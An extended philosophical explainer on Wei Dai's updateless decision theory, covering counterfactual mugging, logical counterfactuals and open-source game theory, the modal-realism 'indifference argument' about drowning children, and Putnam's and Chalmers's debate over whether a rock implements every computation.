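An agent that updates would first rule out P1, because it has seen X and nobody in P1 does. It would then rescale the other two weights to 2/3 and 1/3, making A worth about 6.7 and B about 9.3, so it would also return B. S reaches the same answer without ruling out P1, because P1 adds 20 to both totals and doesn't affect which is larger. As Dai pointed out, S doesn't need to set the weights of such programs to zero and rescale the rest.

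This shortcut depends on valuing each program separately. Suppose S only wants a certain symphony to exist in at least one universe. S would then need to know whether somebody in P1 has written it, even though S can't affect P1.

In a variant of this example, P1 also contains a predictor. Nobody in P1 receives X, as before, but the predictor works out what S would return on X and makes P1 better by 3 if the answer is A. This raises A's total to 24, so S returns A. An agent that updates has already discarded P1, so it still returns B. The two kinds of agent disagree only when a world ruled out by the evidence still depends on the choice.

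### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $100.

Dai wrote this as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin, with the agent starting with $100.

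| | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S pays on heads | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| S refuses on heads | $100 | $100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100 |

S pays. An agent that updates refuses, because it considers only the heads column, where refusing leaves it with $100 and paying leaves it with nothing.

Omega doesn't have to be very reliable, because paying is better as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. Paying costs $100 in half the weight, or $50 on average. Each percentage point is worth 1% of $10,000, or $100, in the other half, which is also $50 on average.

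### Learning without updating

An agent that never changes its weights can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw. It scores higher when it gives a high probability to the colour that comes out, and it gets the best average score by always stating the true proportion of red balls remaining in the urn. The ten balls can be drawn in 3,628,800 possible orders, and S cares equally about all of them.

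Suppose the first ball is red. S's next answer matters only in the orders that start with red, since in the others it receives a different input. In 4/9 of the orders that start with red, the second ball is red too, so S does best to answer 4/9. Bayes's rule gives the same number, because four of the nine remaining balls are red, but S reaches it without concluding that the other orders are unreal.

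### Choosing a whole policy

In Dai's 2009 procedure, which he now calls UDT1, S considers only the input it has actually received. He found a problem with this and corrected it in February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one with the number 1 on the wall and the other with the number 2. Each must say A or B. If their answers differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent cares about only one program, which runs S once on input "1" and once on "2".

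When S receives "1", the value of saying A depends on what S says when it receives "2". By symmetry, S has no reason to expect one answer more than the other, so both options have an expected value of $10 for the two copies together. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies say A and get nothing. A programmer could avoid this by giving S a mathematical intuition that leads it to expect copy 2 to say B, but the programmer would then be solving the problem for S.

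UDT1.1, the corrected version, chooses a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. There are four policies here.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they choose the policy that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B, and they win the money.

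McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the rule formally:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

Here *f* is a policy and *E* is a combination of execution histories, one for each program. M(*f*, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as E describes if S followed *f*. U(E) is the value of that combination, and the sum covers every combination. S finds the policy *f*\* with the highest expected utility, and when an input X arrives, it returns *f*\*(X).

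S can do the whole calculation before it receives any input. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had described something similar. It imagined a table in which the agent's creator lists the best output for every input the agent might receive. No real agent could store or search such a table. Twenty possible inputs and two possible outputs already allow more than a million policies.

### Why include every program?

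Dai made the Level IV multiverse the default because we can't rule it out and might care about it anyway. S would then need preferences about all of mathematics, perhaps a utility function over sentences of set theory. It would try to "optimize" mathematics, as Dai put it, but only the parts that it can reason about and that depend logically on its decisions. Most of mathematics would have no effect on S's choice, just as P1 had none before the predictor arrived, because S's output can't change it. For example, nothing S returns affects whether 7 is prime. Someone who believes in a single universe can still use this theory by putting all the weight on one program, but a theory built for one universe would need new rules to cover many.

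A later argument is aimed at people who put all their weight on a single ordinary universe. Even if only one universe exists, it could be a machine that runs every program by dovetailing. Such a machine needs only a very short program, so a prior that favours simplicity should give this possibility some weight. Observation can't rule it out, because people inside one of its programs would see exactly what we see. Anyone who accepts this has to take all programs into account when making decisions, whether or not they believe in many universes.

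There are two good replies. The argument measures simplicity by the length of a program for a universal machine, and someone who doesn't already think of universes as programs may see no reason to do that. Hutter's point about location also applies, because specifying where we are in the machine may take as much information as describing our universe directly. The argument makes a weight of exactly zero hard to defend, but the weight could still be very small.

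*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* rejects the default for other reasons. Its author sees no direct evidence for a mathematical multiverse, and suspects that people wrongly treat a useful tool for reasoning about our universe as something that exists. He also doubts that any practical agent could form preferences about all of mathematics, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete those that try. If he is right about competition, agents with wider concerns will be rare but not necessarily mistaken, since they may be giving up some success in our universe for results elsewhere that they value more.

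### Supposing something false

Step 3 of the procedure has a serious difficulty. S is a fixed program, so its output on X is as much a mathematical fact as 7 × 8 = 56. If S will return B, then to consider A it must suppose something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so "if S returns A, everyone is happy" and "if S returns A, everyone is miserable" would both be true, and neither would help S decide.

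Ordinary counterfactuals are easier to handle. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an equation gives each variable's value in terms of its causes. To find what would have happened if a particular smoker had never smoked, we delete the equation for smoking, set smoking to "no", and recalculate. Whether this person has the lesion stays the same, because smoking doesn't cause lesions, but the chance of cancer may change, because the model allows smoking to influence it.

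This works because the model specifies what depends on what, but nobody has a similar model of mathematics. If we replace "S returns B on X" with "S returns A on X", we presumably also have to change the output of S′ and the prediction of anyone who has run S. It is less clear what to do about a predictor who has only proved a general theorem about programs like S. Keeping the theorem would contradict the supposition that S returns A on X, but changing it might change what many unrelated programs do.

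The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory explicitly uses counterpossibles. He observed that completing the theory would require specifying how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under an impossible supposition. Dai's theory has the same gap, and McAllister's formula only labels the missing procedure M, without specifying it.

### Where the research stands

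As long as S doesn't yet know what it will do, it can avoid an outright contradiction and give both A and B some probability, much as a person might do for the claim that a large number is prime. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, and they understand it much better than they did in 2009. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the leading approach, logical induction, which treats mathematical statements as stocks whose prices are probabilities, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits. Such prices can give a sensible probability to "the other program will cooperate" long before anyone has a proof.

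Such probabilities still don't determine what would follow from each output. *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* distinguishes two ways to determine this. UDT with conditionals uses the probability of each history given that S returns A, as if S had learned this as news. UDT with logical counterfactuals uses what would be different if S returned A. Suppose that S's output and the answer to some unsolved problem both depend on the same long calculation. The news that S returns A may make a different answer to the problem more likely. Under a logical counterfactual, the answer might have to stay fixed, as the lesion does. The conditional version is better defined, but it risks treating a mere correlation as a reason to act.

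Two recent papers on agents that are part of the world they predict use conditionals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does so partly because conditionals allow new ways for agents to cooperate, and partly because today's machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. It mentions functional decision theory as another candidate. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version of Hutter's ideal agent that uses the universal distribution to predict its own actions along with its observations. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. They don't know whether it would also fail if it picked its own actions. They left out UDT as one of the "more extreme departures"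 from Hutter's framework.

Researchers have made more progress on logical dependence between different programs. FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove a statement if it can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. The system can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both FairBots cooperate, so it can prove that they both cooperate.

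*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends this work, settling several open problems about such programs and refuting an example from an earlier paper. A computer has checked every result. One result is that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate. Levine lists as an open question how long a proof two programs of this kind must be able to search for before they will cooperate.

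These results show that what one program does can depend on what a very different program does, as Dai assumed. They don't solve the problem of counterpossibles, because FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares what would happen if it acted differently. For an agent that does compare, Löb's theorem can lead to a bad choice. Suppose S can take $5 or $10, and acts on the first proof it finds about what each choice brings. Consider the statement "S takes the $5, and if S takes the $10 it gets nothing." If S found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, but only because S doesn't take the $10. A proof would therefore make the whole statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. If S finds that proof before any other, it takes the $5 instead of the $10.

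In 2023 Dai listed the choice between logical conditionals and counterfactuals as one of the problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any problem on the list, and he was no longer sure that UDT was "even on the right track". He added that humans don't know their own source code, so it isn't clear how they could apply the theory even if researchers completed it.

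### Should an agent ignore what it knows?

Other critics object to updatelessness itself, and even a perfect account of logical counterfactuals would not resolve their objections. In counterfactual mugging, they object that the agent pays $100 even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. Schwarz made a similar complaint about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see the million dollars, and taking both boxes would get you that and another $1,000, but functional decision theory treats what you can see as irrelevant and recommends leaving the $1,000 behind.

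The usual defence of paying is that agents who pay do better on average, and that anyone would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked before tossing the coin. Schwarz's side can accept both claims and still deny that paying is rational once the coin has landed. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that gives the same advice as updateless theories but bases it on something like "cooperating with your past self", which it places outside decision theory. Paying would then be like keeping a promise that no longer benefits you.

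People who hold the all-computations view have a stronger defence. If every program runs, the coin also lands tails somewhere, and someone there is $10,000 richer because this agent pays. An agent that cares about both places accepts a small loss here for a large gain there, as S did when it made P2 worse to improve P3. Someone who believes in a single universe, where the coin landed heads, can't use this defence.

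Another objection concerns agents that start with bad weights. In the toy multiverse with the predictor, A is the better output only if P1's weight is more than 1/3. Suppose S gives P1 a weight of 1/2 when a sensible weight would have been 1/4. An ordinary agent would correct the mistake as evidence came in, but S never lowers P1's weight, so it goes on returning A. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that updatelessness greatly magnifies any error in the prior. Some of the theory's supporters want the agent to choose as it would have wanted to before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. "I just would not build a robot that way," the author writes. Bad weights are a serious problem if the weights are beliefs about what is real, but if they are preferences, it is harder to say what would make them mistaken.

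The same author suggests an agent that uses evidential decision theory and everything it knows at the time to decide which commitments to make. It would pay Omega if it had expected to meet such predictors and had committed itself in advance. But he admits this agent could have the same problem if it were free to modify itself from the moment of its creation, when it knew almost nothing.

The objection is strongest when it concerns mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and offering $10,000 if it is even. Before calculating the digit, an agent might give each possibility a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. But if the digit turns out to be odd, every program that computes pi correctly will find that it is odd. The defence that worked for the coin then fails, because even if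 all programs run, nobody anywhere receives the $10,000 for an even digit. *In defense of open minded UDT* describes a further difficulty in setting up the problem. In the imagined case where the digit is even, the agent would eventually calculate that it is even, so it is unclear whether the agent should be able to discover the real digit at all.

An agent that does update on mathematics can also do badly. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program, but it can reason that the agent will work out the prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been certain to ignore what it calculated, the predictor would have put $1 million in the box. This suggests that an updateless agent should ignore some mathematical facts as well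 as observations, but according to Dai's 2023 list, nobody yet knows how to make the most obvious way of doing so work.

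## Do choices matter if every outcome happens anyway?

In the three-program example, S returned B because B had the higher weighted total. But if every possible outcome happens somewhere, it isn't obvious that S can change the total across all of them. Philosophers call this the indifference argument and have debated it since the 1970s, mostly in connection with Lewis's possible worlds.

### The drowning children

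Robert Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, criticized Lewis's idea that "actual" works like "here", which makes our world special only in relation to us. Adams thought our moral judgements treat the actual world as special in itself. We don't think it bad that evils occur in merely possible worlds, but we strongly disapprove of anyone who makes them actual. If the other worlds are as real as ours, he asked, what is wrong with bringing about an evil that would otherwise occur in one of them? He doubted Lewis could give an ethically satisfying answer.

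Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Everything that could happen does happen in some world.
2. What could happen doesn't depend on what you do, so the whole collection of worlds is the same whatever you do.
3. People in other worlds are as real as people in ours, and their lives matter as much.
4. The total amount of good and evil is therefore the same whether you rescue a drowning child or let her drown.
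5. If an action makes no difference to the total, its results give you no reason to do it.

Adams gave the argument only a paragraph. Mark Heller developed it in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). "Modal realism" is the usual name for Lewis's view. Max Cresswell quotes Heller's examples at length in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005). In the simplest example, a child called Righty is drowning, and only Roz can row out to her. Roz obviously must do it, and Heller thought that any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is "just plain wrong".

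Heller then added a distant planet, where another child, Lefty, is drowning and only Lisa can help. Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states until they choose. Each of them will attempt a rescue only if a particular electron in her brain goes into a "spin-up" state, and the laws of physics guarantee that the two electrons end up in opposite states. Exactly one child will therefore survive. Heller thought that Roz might have no clear duty to rescue Righty in this case, since Lefty will live if she doesn't. If Lewis is right, he argued, we are always in Roz's position, because someone in another world makes the opposite choice. But we clearly have a duty to rescue drowning children, so Heller concluded that Lewis is wrong.

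Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, notes that this last inference is controversial, because some philosophers deny that a claim about how we would like the world to be can show how it is. The inference also doesn't help someone who already believes that every outcome happens, and who has to accept the conclusion if the five steps are sound.

### Whose evils are they?

In a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) titled "A Road to Indifference?", Lewis granted that the total good across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does, but he denied that morality is about the total. In passages that Alexander Pruss quotes in his dissertation, *Possible Worlds*, Lewis argued that a virtuous person wants not to be a source of evil, and cares about what happens to the people around her because of what she does. Evils in other worlds, he wrote, "aren't your evils". He thought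 the fixed total was a problem only for "utilitarians of an especially pure sort", who want as much good as possible regardless of where it occurs and who gets it.

This is persuasive for self-interested wishes. As Cresswell says, someone who wants to win a lottery knows that somebody else will win if they don't, but they want to win it themselves. Cresswell found it strange as a claim about morality, though. Some people respond to poverty in distant countries by saying that we are responsible only for our own, but that is a moral position others reject. Lewis needed a reason why a stranger in another world should matter less than one on another continent.

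Miller suggests that we have duties only to people who are both real and causally connected to us. Lewis's other worlds contain real people, but nothing we do can affect them. She applies the same test to a theory in which the future consists of many real branches, all but one of which drop away as time passes. People on those branches are real and causally connected to us, so a woman who decides not to conceive a child would make people who already exist cease to exist. Miller argues that if letting someone drown is wrong, having children would then be a duty. Her test lets Lewis deny that we have duties to people in other worlds, but an updateless agent cannot accept it, because it excludes anyone whose fate depends on the agent's choice logically but not causally.

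A defender of Lewis could instead concede that letting the child drown is permissible when all worlds are considered. Ordinary moral judgements would then be true because they ignore the other worlds, much as "there's no beer" can be true because it ignores the beer in other people's houses. But common sense would still be mistaken whenever anyone thinks about all the worlds.

Richard Gale tried to turn Lewis's appeal to virtue against him, as Pruss reports in his dissertation. Suppose you could murder Mr. Smith. If you don't, your counterpart, the person in another world who most resembles you, will murder Smith's counterpart. Killing Smith would then look like a noble sacrifice of your own virtue to protect your counterpart's. Pruss replied that the same dilemma can arise within one world. Imagine a tyrant who orders you to kill a fellow prisoner. If you refuse, he will execute you and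 make the same demand of up to 999 others in turn until somebody obeys. By killing the prisoner, you would prevent many executions and spare someone else the guilt. Many people still think you should refuse, because your duty is to avoid committing murder, not to minimize the number of murderers.

Pruss thought a different example was more damaging. In it, only one free choice ever occurs in your world, and the laws of nature determine everything else. Exactly one other world matches yours in everything but that choice, which is whether to send a dictator an e-mail that will free a prisoner. By Lewis's rules for statements about what would have happened, if you don't send it, your counterpart in the other world does, and the prisoner there lives. Lewis also explained causation in terms of such statements, so you seem to cause the other prisoner to live by doing nothing. In *The Actual and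 the Possible* (Pruss, 2001), the choice is whether to stick a wet thumb in a light socket. Doing so would be crazy by ordinary standards but heroic on Lewis's view, since your counterpart escapes the pain if and only if you suffer it.

One response is that "the other matching world" refers to a different world depending on which one you are in. In Lewis's system, the same prisoner dies in the same world either way, so nobody gains from your silence. Pruss anticipated this response and pointed out that the same reasoning applies to Smith. If the other prisoner's fate is a fixed fact about his world, Smith's fate is a fixed fact about yours, and sending the e-mail doesn't save him either.

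Lewis thought that each person exists in only one world. Pruss also asked what happens if people exist in many. In that case, you are a murderer in some worlds and a philanthropist in others whatever you do here, and you can no longer say that the evils elsewhere aren't yours. This matters for the all-computations view, on which an agent has instances in many programs. Lewis's reply depends on a boundary between your world and the rest, and such an agent can't tell where that boundary is.

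### Other worlds as mere possibilities

Cresswell thought the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what Lewis meant by a world. He started from a definition of obligation on which you should do something if the worlds open to you include one where you do it that is better than any where you don't. Some world where Roz rescues Righty is better than any where she leaves her to drown, so Roz should rescue her. The definition compares worlds one at a time without adding them up, and it works equally well whether worlds are real places or abstract descriptions.

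Lewis's theory is also an account of what "possible" means. If it is correct, "my counterpart rescues the child" means only "I could have rescued the child". If you fail to rescue the child, the fact that you could have is the reason you are to blame, not an excuse. If no counterpart of yours had rescued the child, you couldn't have either.

Cresswell accepted most of what Heller said about Roz and Lisa. Your obligations might change if a distant part of the actual universe contained someone who always did the opposite of what you do. But whether such a person exists is an ordinary factual question, whereas Lewis's theory is supposed to be true however the facts turn out. Cresswell also argued that the same difficulty arises for people who think other worlds are abstract. They want to say that someone would have certain duties if it were raining. But in their view the rainy worlds are all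 equally abstract, and whatever a person fails to do in one happens in another. If the indifference argument worked, it would show that nobody would have duties if it were raining.

This is a good defence of Lewis if he can keep other worlds distinct from remote parts of the actual one. Cresswell admitted that Lewis might not be able to. The defence is less useful to someone who holds the all-computations view, which is a claim about what exists, not about the meaning of "could". On that view, the program in which the child drowns is running, and that child is as real as Lefty.

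### Is it a Newcomb problem?

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that Lewis overlooked an answer to this question in his own work. Lewis was a causal decision theorist who favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Hill compares your counterpart in another world to the predictor. If you rescue a child, you learn that your counterpart lets one drown, but you don't cause it.

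| | Your counterpart rescues a child | Your counterpart lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You rescue a child | Two live | One lives, one dies |
| You let a child drown | One lives, one dies | Two die |

If you attempt the rescue, one more child lives whatever your counterpart does, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem brings an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor has done. Heller had said it doesn't matter why one choice makes the other inevitable. Hill replies that people who take one box reason the same way, and that anyone who takes both must reject this reasoning. He is undecided about Newcomb's problem, and accepts that the indifference argument is serious if taking one box is right.

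Two cells of the table, however, describe outcomes that cannot happen. If you and your counterpart always act differently, the two children can't both live. Hill therefore needs "impossible worlds", descriptions of how things could not be, and ranks them by how badly they violate the laws of logic and metaphysics. Lewis held that there are no necessary connections between separate things. By that standard, a case in which your action changes and your counterpart's does not is less far-fetched than one in which your decision somehow changes hers. The defence therefore depends on this ranking and on the same kind of impossible supposition that causes trouble for UDT.

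### The list stays the same but the weights change

Supporters of UDT can't use Hill's defence, because an updateless agent takes one box. They need a different reply to Heller, and they can give one while accepting the first two steps of his argument. If every program runs, S can't add a program to the list or remove one.

S can't remove an outcome either. For any finite stretch of history, some program prints it out without running S. Other programs contain near-copies of S, with a line or two changed, that return the opposite answer. A child like Righty therefore survives in some programs and drowns in others, whatever S does. But the programs that run S have weight, and what happens in them depends logically on S's output.

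Suppose programs in which S faces the drowning child and events follow its decision have a total weight of 0.08. Near-copies in which a rescue attempt always occurs have a weight of 0.02, and those in which it never occurs have another 0.02. The remaining 0.88 belongs to programs with no such child.

| Programs | Weight | If S returns "rescue" | If S returns "walk on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run S and follow its output | 0.08 | Child lives | Child drowns |
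| Run a near-copy that always rescues | 0.02 | Child lives | Child lives |
| Run a near-copy that never rescues | 0.02 | Child drowns | Child drowns |
| Total weight in which the child lives | | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total weight in which the child drowns | | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Returning "rescue" moves a weight of 0.08 from one outcome to the other, which is the weight of the programs that depend on S. The near-copies do what they would have done anyway, so S can't help the children who drown in their programs.

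Now suppose the agent only lists which outcomes occur. It adds one point if such a child lives somewhere and subtracts one if such a child drowns somewhere. Both outcomes occur whichever output the agent gives, so both outputs score zero and the agent is indifferent. Counting programs doesn't help, because each of the first three rows contains infinitely many (a programmer can always add lines that do nothing). If the agent multiplies each point by the outcome's weight, "rescue" scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 and "walk on" scores −0.08.

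Heller's example of Roz and Lisa suggests a harder test. If every program runs, some of them run S and then do the reverse of what it returns, as Lisa does the reverse of what Roz does. Suppose these programs have a weight of 0.01, taken from the 0.88. "Rescue" then gives survival a weight of 0.10, and "walk on" gives it 0.03, so the rescue is still worthwhile. But if the reversing programs had a weight of 0.08, survival would have a weight of 0.10 whichever output S returned, and there would be no reason to prefer either one.

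Indifference therefore depends on how much weight the reversing programs have. A measure that favours short programs tends to give them little weight, because reversing an output takes extra instructions. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, three extra bits would reduce a weight of 0.08 to 0.01. Without a measure, there is no basis for counting the programs that follow S more heavily than the ones that reverse it.

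An agent's policy determines which of its instances exist as well as how they act, as Nesov pointed out in a comment on *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021). For example, a grandfather might decide to have children only if his grandchildren would take one box. The list of programs still doesn't change, but the policy changes the weight of histories in which the grandchildren are born.

### Are the weights fixed too?

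One could object that the weights can't be changed any more than the list can. S's answer is a mathematical fact, so the total weight of the outcomes in which the child lives is also a mathematical fact. Dai made a similar point about the whole collection of universes in 1998.

That is true, but it would also be true in a single deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature already settle whether Roz will row out. Few people conclude from this that she needn't row out, because her decision is part of how the past and the laws lead to the child's survival. The indifference argument was distinctive because it claimed that a rescue here is always offset by a death elsewhere, which is false with suitable weights. The remaining puzzle is what S should suppose when it considers the answer it won't give. Hill's ranking would not solve this puzzle for an updateless agent, because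 it treats two instances of S as separate, so that one could act differently while the other stayed the same.

The reply also applies to quantum mechanics. In a blog post, Pruss (2021) argued that quantum multiverse theories "undercut half of ethics", the half concerned with consequences, because preventing an evil only changes which branch you end up in. But quantum branches have weights. The branches in which someone attempts a rescue have most of the weight if her reasoning reliably leads her to attempt it, and little if it reliably leads her to walk on. Pruss is right that both kinds of branch may exist in either case, but that doesn't give them equal weight.

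Some ways of weighting won't work. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* argues that if the world contains infinitely much good and bad, human actions can't change the sum of value, its average, or most weighted measures of it. For example, one rescue doesn't change the average happiness of an infinite universe. The updateless reply needs a measure that gives what depends on S a positive share of a finite total.

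### Does this answer the philosophers?

Lewis could not have used the updateless reply, because his worlds have no weights. He also allowed any combination of events that isn't contradictory, so for every world in which Roz decides to row and does so, another matches it until the last moment, when her arms fail to move. In the programs above, such failures matter little if their weight is small. In Lewis's worlds, there are infinitely many of each kind, and without weights nobody can say that the failures are rare.

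In that sense the reply doesn't address Heller's argument, which was about a total in which everyone counts equally. The updateless agent uses a weighted total instead. Heller could fairly ask why a drowning child should count for less because the program that generates her universe takes more bits to write. One possible answer is that the weights measure how real a universe is, so her death may be a smaller part of what happens. That answer isn't available if the weights only describe what the agent cares about, because then the agent has simply decided to care less about her.

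The second answer is close to Lewis's own. His virtuous person in effect puts all the weight on her own world, so saving the child makes a large difference to what she cares about. The updateless agent instead spreads its weight over many programs. Anyone who believes that every computation exists has good reason to do the same, because you can put all the weight on your own world only if you have just one.

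## What is left of a decision if any object can count as running any computation?

In the updateless reply to the indifference argument, programs that run S and follow its output got a weight of 0.08. This assumes there is a fact about which programs run S, and more generally about where any computation takes place. But according to a well-known argument, an ordinary rock runs every computation a robot's computer runs. If that is right, an agent looking for instances of itself will find them everywhere.

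### Putnam's rock

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton that takes no input. The philosopher David Chalmers set out Putnam's proof and replied to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

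If an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and starts in A, its first four states are A, B, A, B. We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:04 into four one-minute stages. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. The states it passes through in the first minute (s1) therefore don't overlap with those of the second (s2), third (s3) or fourth (s4). If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B.

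| Stage | The rock is in | Switching automaton | Automaton that stays in B once it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s2 | B | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s3 | A | B |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | s4 | B | B |

The rock goes through the right states in the right order, so by this standard it runs the switching automaton. The last column defines A as "s1" and B as "s2, s3 or s4", and under those definitions the same four minutes are a run of a different machine. The method works for an automaton of any size if we divide the time finely enough. A computer with limited memory is a finite automaton, so the rock would run a simulation of a town, including the robot whose program is S.

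Putnam argued against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation, on the grounds that it would give rocks minds. His argument relies on liberal implementation, the view that a system runs a computation whenever some mapping exists from its states to the computation's states. Chalmers did not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" isn't a genuine state of a rock, because he knew of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

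### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping matches only one run of the automaton, while the automaton's rule also covers what it would do in other circumstances. To implement the automaton, an object in any state that maps to A would have to move to one that maps to B, however it got there. The rock fails this test because if a passing cloud had cooled it at 12:01, it might have entered states that the mapping doesn't mention. And if the automaton also has a rule that state C leads to state D, but this run never visits those states, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. Similarly, a video of a conversation reproduces the original sequence, but it won't respond if you ask a different question.

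He then showed how to repair much of Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a "clock", a part that reliably moves through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever it is set. Many rocks would qualify, since a scratch can serve as a dial. Each setting of the dial starts a separate series, which provides states to stand for C and D, and the object then passes the test for every automaton without inputs. To pass for an automaton with inputs, the object must also match the automaton's input-output behavior and keep a record of every input. So if a device has a dial, records its inputs and outputs 0 whatever number you type in, it also implements a program that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

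Chalmers concluded that a computation's states need internal structure. In his final account, each state has many components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own region of the object and must change as the computation's rule requires, whatever states the other components are in. An object without the right structure could meet these conditions only if each of its components recorded everything all the components had done. With three components, such an object would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

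This rules out rocks, but Chalmers left some problems unsolved. He thought the exploding objects should not count as implementations either, but could not say exactly what condition would exclude them. He was not very worried, because no physically possible system is likely to grow like that. Someone who holds the all-computations view has more reason to worry, since some programs generate universes with room for such growth. The requirement of separate regions also seems too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory as they run. A single object can also pass the test for several complex automata at once. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* examines whether other accounts of implementation can avoid that result.

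*Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder by Bishop (2002), rejects Chalmers's main requirement. Bishop argued that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the sequence of states in one run of a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers had already accepted something similar, so the dispute is over whether the sequence is enough for a mind. Chalmers acknowledged a difficult case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which someone blocks a connection that a thinking machine was not going to use. This changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances but not what actually happens, and it is hard to believe that it could end the machine's experience.

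### Dust theory

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes liberal implementation to its extreme. The character Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself with its moments computed out of order, which makes no difference to what the copy experiences. If the order and position of the moments don't matter, no single rock has to contain them all. They could be scattered through space and time like dust, and any possible life would already exist in pieces.

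In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan writes that he doesn't take the idea very seriously but hasn't heard a convincing refutation "on purely logical grounds". Some readers object that the moments of a conscious life must cause one another. He replies that, according to the theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states. His own evidence against the theory is that our universe follows simple and uniform laws. If every arrangement of dust that contains observers were real, those in which chaos surrounds the observers would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one.

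Readers have also asked Egan why his characters pursue any goals, since everything will happen to some version of them anyway. He answers that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. This explains the plot, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. A comment under *Getting Over Dust Theory* suggests ignoring scattered observers because nobody can interact with them. That is a good reason for an agent that considers only what it can cause, but an updateless agent needs a different one.

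### Counting instances in a rock

The oracle that Dai described in 2001 starts by finding all its instances that have significant measure. Suppose an agent that accepts liberal implementation follows a similar procedure but simply counts its instances, and it has to decide whether to rescue a drowning child.

We can read the rock's four stages as a story in which stage 2 is the agent's decision, "rescue" or "walk on", and stage 4 is the result, "lives" or "drowns". Stages 1 and 3 can also each go two ways, so there are 16 possible readings, each produced by some automaton. If the agent's program returns "rescue", the program appears in the eight readings that have "rescue" at stage 2, and the child lives in four of these and drowns in four. If the program returns "walk on", it appears in the other eight readings, which split the same way. Dividing the time into more stages gives more readings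 but the same tie. With infinitely many readings, the fraction in which the child lives would depend on the order in which we list them. Counting instances therefore gives no reason to prefer either choice.

Heller's example of Roz and Lisa was less damaging because S could reply that programs that reverse its output have little weight. That reply doesn't work for a rock, because a rock supports the reversed reading exactly as well as the straightforward one.

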